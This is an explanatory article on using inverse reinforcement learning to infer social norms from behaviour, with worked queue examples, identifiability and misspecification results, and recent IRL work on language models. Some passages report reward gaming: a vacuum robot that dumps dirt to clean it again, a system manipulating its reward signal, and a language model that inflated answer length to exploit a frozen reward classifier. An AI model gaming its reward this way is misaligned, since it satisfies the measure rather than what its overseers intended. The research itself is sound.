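# Learning social norms by inverse reinforcement learning, and why norms that differ across people are hard to learn this way

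## Norms, rewards and the idea of learning one from the other

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what an agent (a person, an animal or another machine) wants from its behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Stuart Russell with introducing the problem in 1998. Helicopter flight was an early application that drew attention to IRL. Researchers inferred from recordings of an expert pilot how the pilot weighed 24 features of the flight, then used the result to train a remote-controlled helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres.

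In the mid-2010s some AI researchers suggested a larger use for the same idea. A machine that can infer a pilot's priorities from flight recordings might also infer human values from the way people behave, so nobody would have to write those values down. To do this, it would need to learn social norms, like keeping quiet in a library or waiting one's turn. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, doubted that IRL could learn norms on its own. They argued that it doesn't distinguish actions that benefit the person acting from actions that benefit the community, or norms that bind everyone from norms that bind only some people.

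### What a norm is

Malle and colleagues define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand that others follow it too. They use "prevalence" for the share of the community that follows a norm. Normative demand is how strongly members require one another to follow it.

In their example, many people put milk in their coffee, but nobody demands this of anybody else, so it is a widespread preference. Getting in line to order the coffee is a norm, because people expect it of each other. An observer who only counted how many people did each would find that both are common.

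Prevalence and demand usually rise together. As a first approximation, Malle and colleagues treat demand as a linear function of prevalence and other factors, such as how severe the consequences of a violation are. They say that the exact relationship is unknown, and they describe cases where the two diverge. When a community's norms are changing, people may still strongly demand something that many of them have stopped doing. Nearly everyone may also follow a norm that people demand only mildly, if they benefit from conforming.

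Demands vary in strength. English phrases for them range from "it is suggested" to "it is required", and from "it is frowned upon" to "it is forbidden". Malle and colleagues represent demand as a number between 0 (prohibited) and 1 (prescribed), with 0.5 for an optional action. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) later defined a norm by five items: a community, a context, an action, a demand with its direction and force, and a prevalence. The statement "people queue" therefore leaves most of a norm unspecified, including who the people are, where they queue, and how much they would mind if someone did not.

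A sanction is an expression of disapproval or a punishment that follows a violation. Sanctions are common, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes communities as maintaining their norms partly through the pressure that members put on transgressors. Some theorists include sanctions in the definition of a norm. Malle and colleagues leave them out because a community could have a norm that nobody has ever needed to enforce.

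Norms also depend heavily on the setting. When the same researchers asked people which actions were called for in everyday scenes, such as a board room and a jogging path, 95% of the norms people named applied to only one scene. Norms also vary within a scene by role, a position such as teacher, owner or guest that changes which norms apply to the person holding it. In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) showed people pictures of places and asked what one is supposed to do there. Before each picture, they told participants which role to imagine themselves in, because a waiter and a customer in the same restaurant are supposed to do very different things.

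### Rewards, in a queue for coffee

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to choose actions that maximize its reward. Its terms are easiest to understand through a concrete example, such as a café with one till.

A state is the situation at a given moment, such as "two people ahead of me". An action is something the customer can do in that state: wait, push in at the front, or leave. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A patient customer's policy might be to wait with probability 0.95 and leave with probability 0.05, whatever the length of the line. A reward function scores states or actions by how much the customer wants them. Suppose getting the coffee scores 10 and each minute of waiting scores −1.

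The value function gives the total reward the customer can expect from a state onward, under a given policy. Researchers usually give later rewards slightly less weight than immediate ones. Suppose a reward one minute away counts for 0.9 of its size, each person ahead takes a minute to serve, and the customer always waits. At the till the value is 10. With one person ahead it is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and with two people ahead it is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2.

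A customer who pushes in ahead of two people gets the coffee at once and scores 10, compared with 6.2 for waiting. Under these rewards the best policy is to push in, but most people don't. To make waiting the better choice, the reward function must also include a penalty of more than 3.8 for pushing in.

Reinforcement learning finds a policy from given rewards, whereas IRL looks for a reward function that would explain a set of demonstrations. Demonstrations are recorded sequences of situations and the actions someone took in them. A customer who waits behind two people is evidence of a penalty above 3.8, if the observer already knows how much that customer values the coffee and dislikes waiting, and assumes that the customer chooses well.

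The penalty inferred from the customer's waiting could represent fear of a scene, concern for the two people in front, or respect for the rule, since all three produce the same behaviour. The reward values are also uncertain. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that a large set of reward functions typically fits the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because it gives the customer no reason to prefer one action over another. How a learner chooses among the candidates depends on the inference method, which the next section covers.

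### Why learn values from behaviour

IRL first appealed for a practical reason, which is that showing a machine how to do a task can be easier than writing down a reward function for it. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, where it is hard to specify exactly how to trade off the different things a driver cares about. Learning the reward function also has an advantage over copying the driver's policy. As Arora and Doshi explain, a small change in the environment may make a policy useless, while the reward function often carries over. If the café opens a second till, a rule for where to stand may no longer apply, but customers still want coffee and dislike waiting.

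Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, extended the idea to human values in general. They point out that a machine can meet its specification and still behave badly, and they repeat a textbook example. A robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, when the designer should have asked for a clean floor. If the robot can empty its container, it will dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over.

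That mistake is easy to fix once someone notices it. Russell and colleagues expected much worse trouble with machines that act on their own across many domains, and they gave the law as an example. Writing a function that captures an entire body of law was far beyond researchers' abilities. Russell and colleagues argued that even a literal rendition would work badly, because legislators write laws for human readers, who apply them flexibly and presumably already hold background values that a machine may lack. Ordinary reinforcement learning, where the designer supplies a reward signal, had a different weakness, because a sufficiently capable system might find ways to manipulate the signal instead of doing what it was meant to encourage.

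They concluded that researchers should look for ways to build systems that acquire values while running, and wrote cautiously that IRL "may offer a viable approach". It was one of several suggestions, which also included methods with other assumptions about how people think and methods modelled on how humans acquire their ethical values. The passage describes a system that infers the preferences of one actor, "another rational or nearly rational actor". This differs from learning a norm, which in Malle and colleagues' sense needs a community whose members make demands on each other.

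Others soon discussed the proposal as a way to teach machines ethics, including norms. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) presents the supporters' argument that human values may change over time and are far too complex to program by hand, so it looks safer to let the machine keep learning them from people. Kasenberg and colleagues did not accept this conclusion and preferred a learner that infers explicit rules from behaviour. Scheutz also co-wrote the 2019 paper with Malle and Bello, so the best-known criticisms of IRL as a way to learn norms come partly from one research group, which had its own alternative to offer.

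### The two limits

Malle and colleagues make their objection in one sentence of a review of ways machines might learn norms. They grant that IRL can pick up patterns of behaviour in specific contexts and may even register degrees of demand. But they write that, "without further enrichment", it cannot distinguish actions that benefit the individual agent from actions that benefit the community, or norms that hold for some people from norms that do not hold for others. They offer no proof or experiment for either claim.

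For the first claim they cite *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017). Its own wording is that a learner which had seen the right behaviour in every situation "might know what to do, but not why to do it". The paper also describes a small simulated shop, where an agent with 50 dollars finds a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the agent. The agent can buy the trinket, or walk out with it and risk a penalty of 100 if caught. Ignoring a small charge for time spent in the shop, buying yields 60 − 30 = 30. Stealing yields 60 minus 100 times the chance of being caught, which is more than 30 whenever that chance is below 30%. A reinforcement learner in this shop will learn to steal, and so will an IRL system that takes it as its model.

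Arnold and colleagues use the shop example to show that a learner inherits the faults of the people it watches, which is a problem for almost any method that learns from examples. The example supports the first limit only indirectly. The reward function that explains the theft is the thief's own and doesn't include the shopkeeper's loss. If the same agent had paid because it cared about the shopkeeper, an observer could have explained the purchase equally well by a fear of getting caught.

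Malle and colleagues illustrate the second claim with a machine that watches students and teachers in a classroom and infers that the teacher violates norms. They leave out the details, but these are easy to supply. Most people in the room sit and raise a hand before speaking, while the teacher stands and talks without asking. If the machine assumes that the same reward function fits everyone, it will learn mostly from the students, who outnumber the teacher, and will give the teacher's ordinary conduct a low score. "Violates norms" is a loose description, because a reward function contains scores and no rules to violate. Malle and colleagues make this point themselves later, when they complain that such methods learn how to behave without learning any representation of a norm. A later section contains a numerical version of this example.

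The phrase "without further enrichment" limits the claim to plain IRL and leaves open what an extended version could do. A designer might record each person's role as part of the state, so that the machine can learn different rewards for teachers and students. Or the designer might assume that people give some weight to the rewards of others and have the machine estimate how much. Both versions would still be IRL, but each adds something that plain demonstrations do not supply. Another year of film from the same classroom would not supply it either if the machine still used a single reward function for everyone. The authors recommend a hybrid, in which designers give the machine an initial set of legal, moral and social norms, and it then revises them from instruction, from people's behaviour and its consequences, and from approval and disapproval.

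The 2020 chapter by Malle, Rosen and colleagues has a similar qualifier, "without further differentiation", but a different objection. It objects that a reward function does not distinguish other people's personal preferences from the norms of the community, as in the earlier contrast between milk and queuing. This problem is separate from the two limits, since a norm that binds and benefits everyone may still look like a shared taste to an observer.

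### What the learner sees

In the standard definition of IRL, which Arora and Doshi give, the learner sees only states and actions and has to find the reward function. Kasenberg and colleagues define the problem in the same way. Malle and colleagues describe IRL differently, which can mislead a newcomer. They say the machine observes other agents' behaviour "as well as the rewards and punishments those agents receive", and derives from both a value function that encodes the proper behaviours. But the example they cite for the method, *Encouragement of Right Social Norms by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arai and Suzuki, 2014), uses the standard definition, with one agent estimating a reward function by observing the behaviour of a "master".

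The word "reward" is part of the trouble, because in everyday speech it means something other people give, such as praise or a prize. In reinforcement learning, a reward is a score for how much the agent wants something, and it can't be observed directly. If a customer pushes into a queue and the others shout, a machine can observe the shouting but has to infer how much the customer minds it.

The output differs too, because a value function depends on the circumstances as well as the rewards. The value of 6.2 in the café assumes two people ahead and one till. If a second till opened, that value would change, but the rewards of 10 for the coffee and −1 for each minute of waiting would stay the same.

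Rewards and punishments given by other people are therefore evidence beyond what standard IRL assumes. They are informative about normative demand in particular. For example, a machine that has watched only an orderly queue has never seen how the other customers treat someone who jumps it.

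## How a reward function is inferred from behaviour

Suppose an observer films the line at an ice-cream stand for an afternoon. Of the 100 people who arrive to find others waiting, 95 join the back of the line and 5 cut in. Nobody objects or gives a reason, so the observer's only evidence is what people do on film. IRL can infer a reward function from this evidence, but only with several assumptions that don't come from the film.

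### From a film to a reward function

The observer first converts the film into demonstrations, such as "two people ahead, waited". When an expert parks a car, software can log the states and actions directly, but ordinary video has no such log. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post for the AI Alignment Forum's series on value learning, argue that deciding what counts as an action can prejudge what someone values. Their example is a pilot who hits back by reflex when someone attacks him. Whether the blow reveals anything about what he wants depends on what went on in his head, which a camera can't record.

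Next the observer picks features, which are measurable properties of a situation or action that the person might care about. At the stand these could be the minutes spent waiting, whether the customer gets an ice cream, and whether they cut in. The reward is usually a weighted sum of the features, so learning the reward means learning the weights. This makes the problem much smaller, but the learned reward can't include a feature that the observer left out, such as the delay to everyone behind the customer.

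The observer also needs a model of choice, which is a rule connecting rewards to actions. The simplest is strict optimality, where people always take the action with the highest total reward. A more forgiving rule is the softmax, where better actions are more likely but people sometimes take worse ones:

P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β × Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward a person can expect from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. The sum runs over all available actions b, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best action. Researchers call people who choose this way Boltzmann-rational, or noisily rational.

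The program then searches for the weights, usually in a loop. It picks some weights, works out how a person with those weights would behave, compares that behaviour with the demonstrations, and adjusts the weights. Working out the behaviour is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which the program has to solve in every round. The same step can be used to check the finished reward. If planning with that reward produces simulated people who mostly cut in, something has gone wrong.

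### The first algorithms

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumes strict optimality. Each observed choice then gives an inequality, because the chosen action must be worth at least as much as every alternative. An inequality of this kind showed that the café customer's penalty for pushing in had to exceed 3.8. Many rewards satisfy such inequalities, so Ng and Russell choose the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. A computer can find this reward efficiently by linear programming, a standard technique for optimizing under linear constraints.

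The tie-breaker is a heuristic, because nothing customers do shows that they prefer waiting by the widest possible margin. In the café, a bigger penalty always gives a wider margin, so the inferred penalty would depend on the upper limit the programmer set.

Strict optimality also fits the ice-cream stand poorly. If people always take the best action, and some wait while others in the same position cut in, both actions must be equally good. The learned reward would then not reflect that 95 people waited and only 5 cut in.

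Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, uses the softmax instead. It starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward before seeing any data, and multiplies it by the probability of each observed action under that candidate:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Suppose two candidate reward functions for the ice-cream stand are equally probable at the start, with β = 1. In the first, waiting is worth 3 more than cutting in, so the observer expects about 5% of people to cut in. In the second, waiting is worth only 1 more, so the observer expects about 27% to cut in. A single customer who waits favours the first candidate by 1.3 to 1, while the whole afternoon's observations favour it by about 14 million to 1. The Bayesian calculation gives a probability for every candidate, so the observer can see how much doubt is left. However,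 it requires a lot of computation, and Steinhardt and Evans note that most work approximates it.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a fault in applying the softmax one action at a time. Three routes from A to B might be equally good, with two of them starting on the same road. A driver who chooses at random between the two first roads, and again where the shared road forks, takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, even though all three are equally good.

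They therefore applied the exponential rule to whole paths, so that routes with equal rewards get equal probabilities. When the outcomes of actions are certain, the rule is

P(path) ∝ exp(θ · f(path))

where f(path) lists the totals of each feature along the path and θ lists the weights. Many different distributions over paths would reproduce the average feature totals in the data. Ziebart and colleagues take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds no preferences beyond those totals. Finding the weights is then a matter of repeatedly following a gradient, the direction in which the demonstrations become more likely:

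gradient = observed average feature counts − expected average feature counts under the current weights

If the drivers in the data use more motorway on average than the current weights predict, the algorithm raises the weight on motorway. It stops when the observed and predicted averages match for every feature.

Ziebart and colleagues tested this on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 states, and 22 features described the road types, speeds, lanes and turns. On 7,403 trips not used in training, the program's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual one. The action-by-action softmax reached 77.3%, and predicting the fastest route reached 72.4%. The gaps are modest, but the weights were also useful because they expressed the drivers' aversions in seconds. The method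 pooled the drivers, learning one set of weights for all 25.

### The ice-cream queue in numbers

The gradient can be illustrated at the ice-cream stand with a single feature, which is 1 if a customer cuts in and 0 if they wait. Set β to 1, and suppose the feature's observed average is 0.05. With a weight of 0, the softmax predicts that half the customers will cut in, so the gradient is 0.05 − 0.5 = −0.45 and the search lowers the weight. At a weight of −1, the prediction is 0.27 and the gradient is −0.22. At −2, they are 0.12 and −0.07. At −3.5, the prediction is 0.03, which is too low, so the gradient is positive. The search converges when the prediction is 0.05.

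With only two actions, the softmax also gives the answer directly. Dividing the probability of waiting by the probability of cutting in cancels the denominators, which leaves

β × [Q(wait) − Q(cut in)] = ln(95/5) = 2.94

The observer learns only this number. Adding 100 to the value of both actions wouldn't change it, so the observer can't tell from the film whether customers are having a good time. The observer also can't separate the difference in value from β. If β is 1, waiting is worth 2.94 more than cutting in. If customers are half as reliable, with β at 0.5, it is worth 5.89 more. The film would look the same whether a community cared a lot about queuing but behaved erratically or cared mildly and behaved consistently.

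Filming more customers would narrow the confidence interval for the figure but would not reduce the uncertainty about β. With 100 customers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.0 to 3.8. With 10,000 customers in the same proportions, it would run from 2.85 to 3.03.

To get from 2.94 to a penalty for cutting in, the observer has to know the other rewards. Suppose everyone at the stand arrives behind two people and has the café customer's rewards, so that waiting is worth 6.2 and being served at once is worth 10. The penalty is then 3.8 + 2.94 = 6.74 if β is 1, and 9.69 if β is 0.5. Under strict optimality, the observer could conclude only that the penalty was above 3.8. The softmax gives a precise figure, but that figure depends on an assumption about β. It also combines every motive for waiting into one number and treats 100 different people as one person who cuts in 5% of the time.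 Later sections cover these last two problems.

### Rewards that fit equally well

A quantity is identifiable if, given the model's assumptions, no other value would fit the data equally well. One problem is that a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour if people are assumed to be strictly optimal. The softmax removes this problem, because with zero rewards it predicts that half the customers will cut in, and the film shows that they don't.

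Another problem survives the softmax. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that a reward function can change in a systematic way without changing which policies are best. This is potential-based shaping:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor (0.9 in the café), and Φ, the potential, can assign any number to each state. Entering s′ adds γΦ(s′) to a person's reward. Leaving it one step later subtracts Φ(s′), discounted by a further factor of γ, so the two terms cancel.

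In the queue, let the potential be 5 when one person is ahead and 0 otherwise, and let the penalty for cutting in be 6.74. The scores change as follows.

| What the customer does | Original score | Score after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Waits a minute with two people ahead | −1 | 3.5 |
| Waits a minute with one person ahead | −1 | −6 |
| Gets served at the till | 10 | 10 |
| Cuts in ahead of two people | 3.26 | 3.26 |
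| Cuts in ahead of one person | 3.26 | −1.74 |

From two people back, waiting is worth 3.5 − 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2, the same as before. From one person back, waiting is worth 4.74 more than cutting in under either set of scores, so customers would behave identically with either reward. But an observer trying to read a norm off the right-hand column would wrongly conclude that people enjoy their first minute in line, and that cutting in ahead of one person is much worse than cutting in ahead of two.

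Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much freedom of this kind there is. They assume a softmax chooser and an observer who knows β, the discount factor, how actions change the state, and the exact probability of every action. The rewards that fit are then

R(s, a) = (1/β) × ln P(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

for any function v whatsoever. Behaviour supplies the first term, and the rest is free. In a problem with 10 states and 3 actions there are 30 rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only 20 independent numbers and leaves 10 undetermined, one for each state. Cao and colleagues trace this to the way a person's choices mix the reward they get now with the value of where they will end up.

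### Watching people in a second environment

As long as nothing changes, it doesn't matter which of the candidate scores the observer picks, because they all predict the same behaviour. The choice matters when a machine uses the learned scores in a new situation. Suppose the stand opens a second till, so that a minute's wait takes a customer from two people back straight to being served. With the original scores, waiting is now worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, which is 4.74 more than cutting in, and about 9 customers in 1,000 will cut in. If the observer has stored the shaped score of 3.5 for that minute, waiting appears to be worth 12.5, and the observer predicts that only about 1 in 10,000 will cut in.

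Filming the stand with two tills would show which scores are wrong, because those scores predict the wrong behaviour there. Cao and colleagues proved more generally that the reward is identifiable, up to a constant added everywhere, if an observer sees people with the same reward act under two different discount factors, or in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects. "Sufficiently different" means here that no pair of adjustments of the v kind, other than constants, could cancel out across the two environments. In practice the environments need to differ clearly, because if they are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the reward.

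A deadline can also help identify the reward. As it approaches, the future counts for less, so changes in behaviour begin to separate immediate rewards from later ones. Cao and colleagues show that this can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same over time, the observer knows the value of the final state, and people's actions lead to varied enough sequences of states.

These results hold only if the reward stays the same while the environment changes. Adding a second till plausibly meets that condition, because it changes how fast the line moves but probably doesn't change people's views on queuing. Moving from a board room to a jogging path doesn't meet it, because most of the norms that Malle and colleagues collected applied to only one scene. An observer who moves between scenes may therefore be collecting evidence about different norms rather than more evidence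 about the same one.

### Preferences or bad planning

So far the observer has known how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The softmax with a particular β is one planner. Even an observer who knows exactly what the person does in every situation learns nothing about the reward, because for any reward function, some planner would produce the same behaviour.

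Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and they show that some absurd pairs are among the simplest. In one, the reward is always zero, and the planner ignores rewards and outputs the observed behaviour anyway. In another, people get a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do, and the planner chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. Reversing both the reward and the planner's preference gives a third pair, in which people lose 1 for whatever they actually do and always choose the action with the lowest immediate reward.

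Sensible explanations can be reversed too, as the ice-cream stand shows. The film fixes β times the difference in value at 2.94. If β is −1, the difference is −2.94, which describes 100 people who would prefer to cut in but reliably choose the option they like less. This explanation is hardly more complicated than the usual one, since it adds only a minus sign. A second till wouldn't rule it out either, because these people would choose the worse option there as well.

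The formal claim, that the absurd pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be, holds for any programming language in which a few basic operations, such as flipping a sign or picking the largest number, can be written as short programs. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation of human behaviour is much more complex than the absurd ones. They argue informally that describing human biases takes a lot of detail and that people disagree a lot about what is rational. The reversal argument doesn't depend on this conjecture.

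People nonetheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. Requiring β to be positive is a mild one that few would dispute. The harder question for IRL is how accurate the rest of the model of choice has to be.

### When the model of choice is wrong

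Some errors come from wrong assumptions about what people know or can do. A tourist who walks to the front without noticing the line seems not to mind cutting in. If a rail makes cutting in impossible and the observer hasn't seen it, every customer seems to prefer queuing. Steinhardt and Evans describe a similar case, in which a person walks to a café without knowing that it has closed. A program that assumes people know everything relevant will infer that the person wanted a walk.

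Other errors concern how people plan. Steinhardt and Evans simulated Alice, a character who has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work and does it on the last one. After six days, a program that assumed she chose well, apart from some random noise, gave a very high probability that she cared less about the task than about avoiding the work. When she finally did it, the program treated the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate went back to roughly where it had started. Another version, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, the common tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate, never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

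In a mathematical analysis, *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) report that inference that assumes strict optimality is highly sensitive to errors in the model of choice, while inference that assumes the softmax tolerates moderate ones. For example, a wrong value of β does not change the order in which the learned reward ranks policies. None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions change the state.

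Assuming the wrong discount factor changes the penalty inferred at the stand. If the true value is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.8, waiting behind two people seems to be worth 4.6 instead of 6.2, and the inferred penalty for cutting in rises from 6.74 to 8.34. The error is noticeable but not disastrous, because everything except the penalty was already known.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that without such knowledge the damage can be much worse. However small the error in the discount factor, for some reward functions the learned reward is almost unrelated to the true one. Shaping explains why. If having one person ahead has a potential of 1,000, then at a discount factor of 0.9 a waiting customer gains 900 on entering that state and loses 1,000 one step later, which also counts for 900. At 0.89 the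 loss counts for only 890, so the customer is 10 better off, as much as the ice cream is worth. With a larger potential, an even smaller error would have the same effect.

They also found that with any continuous model of choice, including the softmax, a small error in the observed behaviour can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. One reason is that a small change in behaviour can reverse which action appears to be preferred. For example, waiting is the preferred action if 51 of 100 customers wait, but cutting in is preferred if only 49 do.

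These results concern guarantees and worst cases, so they don't imply that a typical application will go badly wrong. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of the problems. Limiting the set helped when only the penalty was unknown, but it is hard to make sure that the set still contains the true reward.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews attempts to improve the models of human choice instead. In experiments by Chan and colleagues, wrong models of choice caused large errors in the learned reward, but the errors shrank as the models got better. Learning the model of choice from data has proved difficult in practice, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies when the same data must also reveal the reward. Skalse and Abate doubt that any model of human choice will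 ever be free of error outside very narrow domains.

### IRL for language models

How much these problems matter depends on what IRL is used for. Skalse and Abate distinguish using it to imitate someone from using it to find out what they want. For imitation, the learned reward can be wrong about the person's motives as long as it leads to the right behaviour. Much of the recent work on language models uses IRL for imitation.

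Developers often train a language model on demonstrations by supervised fine-tuning, which is plain imitation of a policy: the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains why IRL might do better. A model that strays from the examples ends up in situations they never covered, so bounds on how far plain imitation falls short grow with the square of the task's length. A learned reward can still guide the model in those situations.

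Classical algorithms don't transfer directly to language models, which have far too many possible states for a program to plan through them all. *rePIRL* (2026) therefore learns the reward and the policy together, and uses expert solutions to learn a score for each step of a model's reasoning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) addresses the case where no demonstrator is fully reliable. Its language-model test uses arithmetic questions that take one to five calls to simple tools, and its baseline is a maximum-entropy method that gives each demonstrator a separate β.

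*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes PARED, a method whose reward a person can read. PARED reduces each answer to eight numbers, including scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the mix of topics, and the length. A simple classifier then learns to tell the demonstrations from the model's own answers using only these numbers, their squares and their products. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that it is a demonstration. Training pushes the model towards answers with a higher reward and refits the classifier to the new answers along the way. This loop resembles the maximum-entropy gradient, which also compares the features of the demonstrations with those of the behaviour that the current reward produces.

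The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 4,000 demonstrations written for either adults or children. Another AI system compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, with ties excluded. Fine-tuning on the demonstrations won 79.0% of the comparisons. Applying PARED after fine-tuning raised this to 85.8%, so the demonstrations contained useful information that fine-tuning alone did not capture. PARED without fine-tuning won only 72.1%. On Gemma 3, PARED after fine-tuning won 61.8%, and the improvement was mostly in the answers for children.

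A readable reward makes failures easier to diagnose, but a model can still exploit it. When the researchers fitted the classifier once and then froze it, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), although the demonstrations averaged 532. The classifier's weights showed that it rewarded length, which the model had learned to exploit. The final win rate with the frozen classifier was 58.1%. Refitting the classifier during training kept answers near 648 tokens and gave the 85.8% win rate.

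Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from another language model, GPT-5.1, rather than from people. The reward measures how an answer differs from what the trained model currently writes, so it shrinks as the two become alike. A feature the model already gets right would earn little weight, however strongly the demonstrator favours it. This reward is acceptable for improving a model's answers, but its weights are a poor guide to what the demonstrator favours.

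Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to learn values more directly. They start from a list of named values, learn a separate reward for what each one means in a given setting, and then learn how much weight each agent gives to each value. They test this on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers on a road network modelled on Shanghai's. In the driving case, the values are correlated, which makes the weights harder to recover, because when a route serves two values at once it is hard to tell which of them the driver cared about.

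## Telling a norm from a desire or a habit

Malle and colleagues give the example of a hot day at the beach, where many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line follows a norm. If nobody in a film of the beach objects to anything, an observer has to look for clues to the norm in the behaviour itself.

### Clues in behaviour

Malle and colleagues suggest that a norm is more likely when many people do something in very similar ways. People stand in line in much the same way, one behind another, but they eat ice cream at different speeds, sitting down or walking about. Uniformity has other causes, though. Nearly everyone walks upright, but they point out that this is just convenient for human bodies. Commuters may also take the same seats every morning out of habit.

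An observer can learn more from what people give up. Everyone at the stand would rather order as soon as they arrive, so waiting leaves them worse off than ordering at once would. For the café customer behind two people, the difference was 3.8. Wanting ice cream doesn't explain why people would accept that loss. But people also accept losses for their own later benefit, as patients do at the dentist's, so the observer has to know what else a person might want.

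A benefit to other people is also evidence of a norm, as with tipping or holding a door open. Malle and colleagues add that when someone does something rare that visibly harms another person, such as taking that person's ice cream instead of buying one, it suggests that they have broken a prohibition. Benefits are also ambiguous evidence, because the ice-cream seller benefits every customer but does it for money, and some people hold doors open out of kindness.

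To use drawbacks and benefits as evidence, a machine would have to infer people's goals and compare what they did with what they could have done. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) compared demonstrations with alternatives that would have earned more reward, and inferred that something must have ruled those alternatives out. Malle and colleagues therefore slightly overstated the gap when they wrote in 2019 that no existing algorithm could use this information, although the 2018 paper dealt with safety limits for robots and did not consider benefits to others.

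### Why an obeyed prohibition leaves nothing to see

Prohibitions are harder to detect than prescriptions because, as Malle and colleagues note, people who obey a prohibition usually do nothing that an observer could record. If a park forbids people to cross its lawn, a film of the park shows them walking on the path. The film would look the same if crossing were allowed but nobody wanted to.

Counting how many people refrain from an act doesn't show whether a norm forbids it. At the ice-cream stand, 95 of the 100 people who could have cut in waited instead. In the park, nobody crossed the lawn, but nobody climbed the lamp-posts or walked backwards either. By that measure, a made-up prohibition on anything nobody does has a prevalence of 100%. The lawn differs from the lamp-posts because some people would have crossed it if they had felt free to. The observer therefore has to estimate what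 people would do without the rule.

### Inferring a rule from what people avoid

Constraint inference, a branch of IRL, relies on such an estimate. A constraint makes certain states or actions unavailable, however much reward they would bring. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) starts from a known environment and reward, such as a preference for short routes. Its program uses the maximum-entropy rule to predict how often an unconstrained person would take each path. For each candidate constraint, it adds up the probability of the paths that the constraint would rule out. It discards any candidate that a demonstration violates and adopts the remaining one with the highest total. It then updates its predictions and repeats the search until another constraint would barely improve the fit.

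Suppose that 30% of free walkers would cross the lawn, and that the observer films 20 walkers, none of whom crosses. Without a rule, the probability of seeing no crossings is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. If a rule makes crossing unavailable, the remaining paths share all the probability, so each becomes 1/0.7 times as likely as before. Over 20 walkers this gives

(1/0.7)²⁰ ≈ 1,250

so a "no crossing" rule makes the film about 1,250 times likelier. If only 1 lawn in 100 has such a rule, and nothing else could keep people off the grass, the film raises the odds of a rule from 1:99 to about 13:1.

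The strength of this evidence depends heavily on the estimate that 30% of free walkers would cross the lawn. If the lawn is out of everyone's way and only 1% would cross it, 20 walkers give a ratio of just 1.2, and the observer would have to film about 710 walkers to get the same evidence as before. Scobee and Sastry saw this effect in a simulated grid, where agents travelled from the bottom left to the bottom right. Their program failed to detect a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because hardly any agent would have moved that way anyway. Some of the strongest norms are hard to detect for the same reason. A film of a park contains almost no evidence of a norm against stabbing people, since so few walkers would want to.

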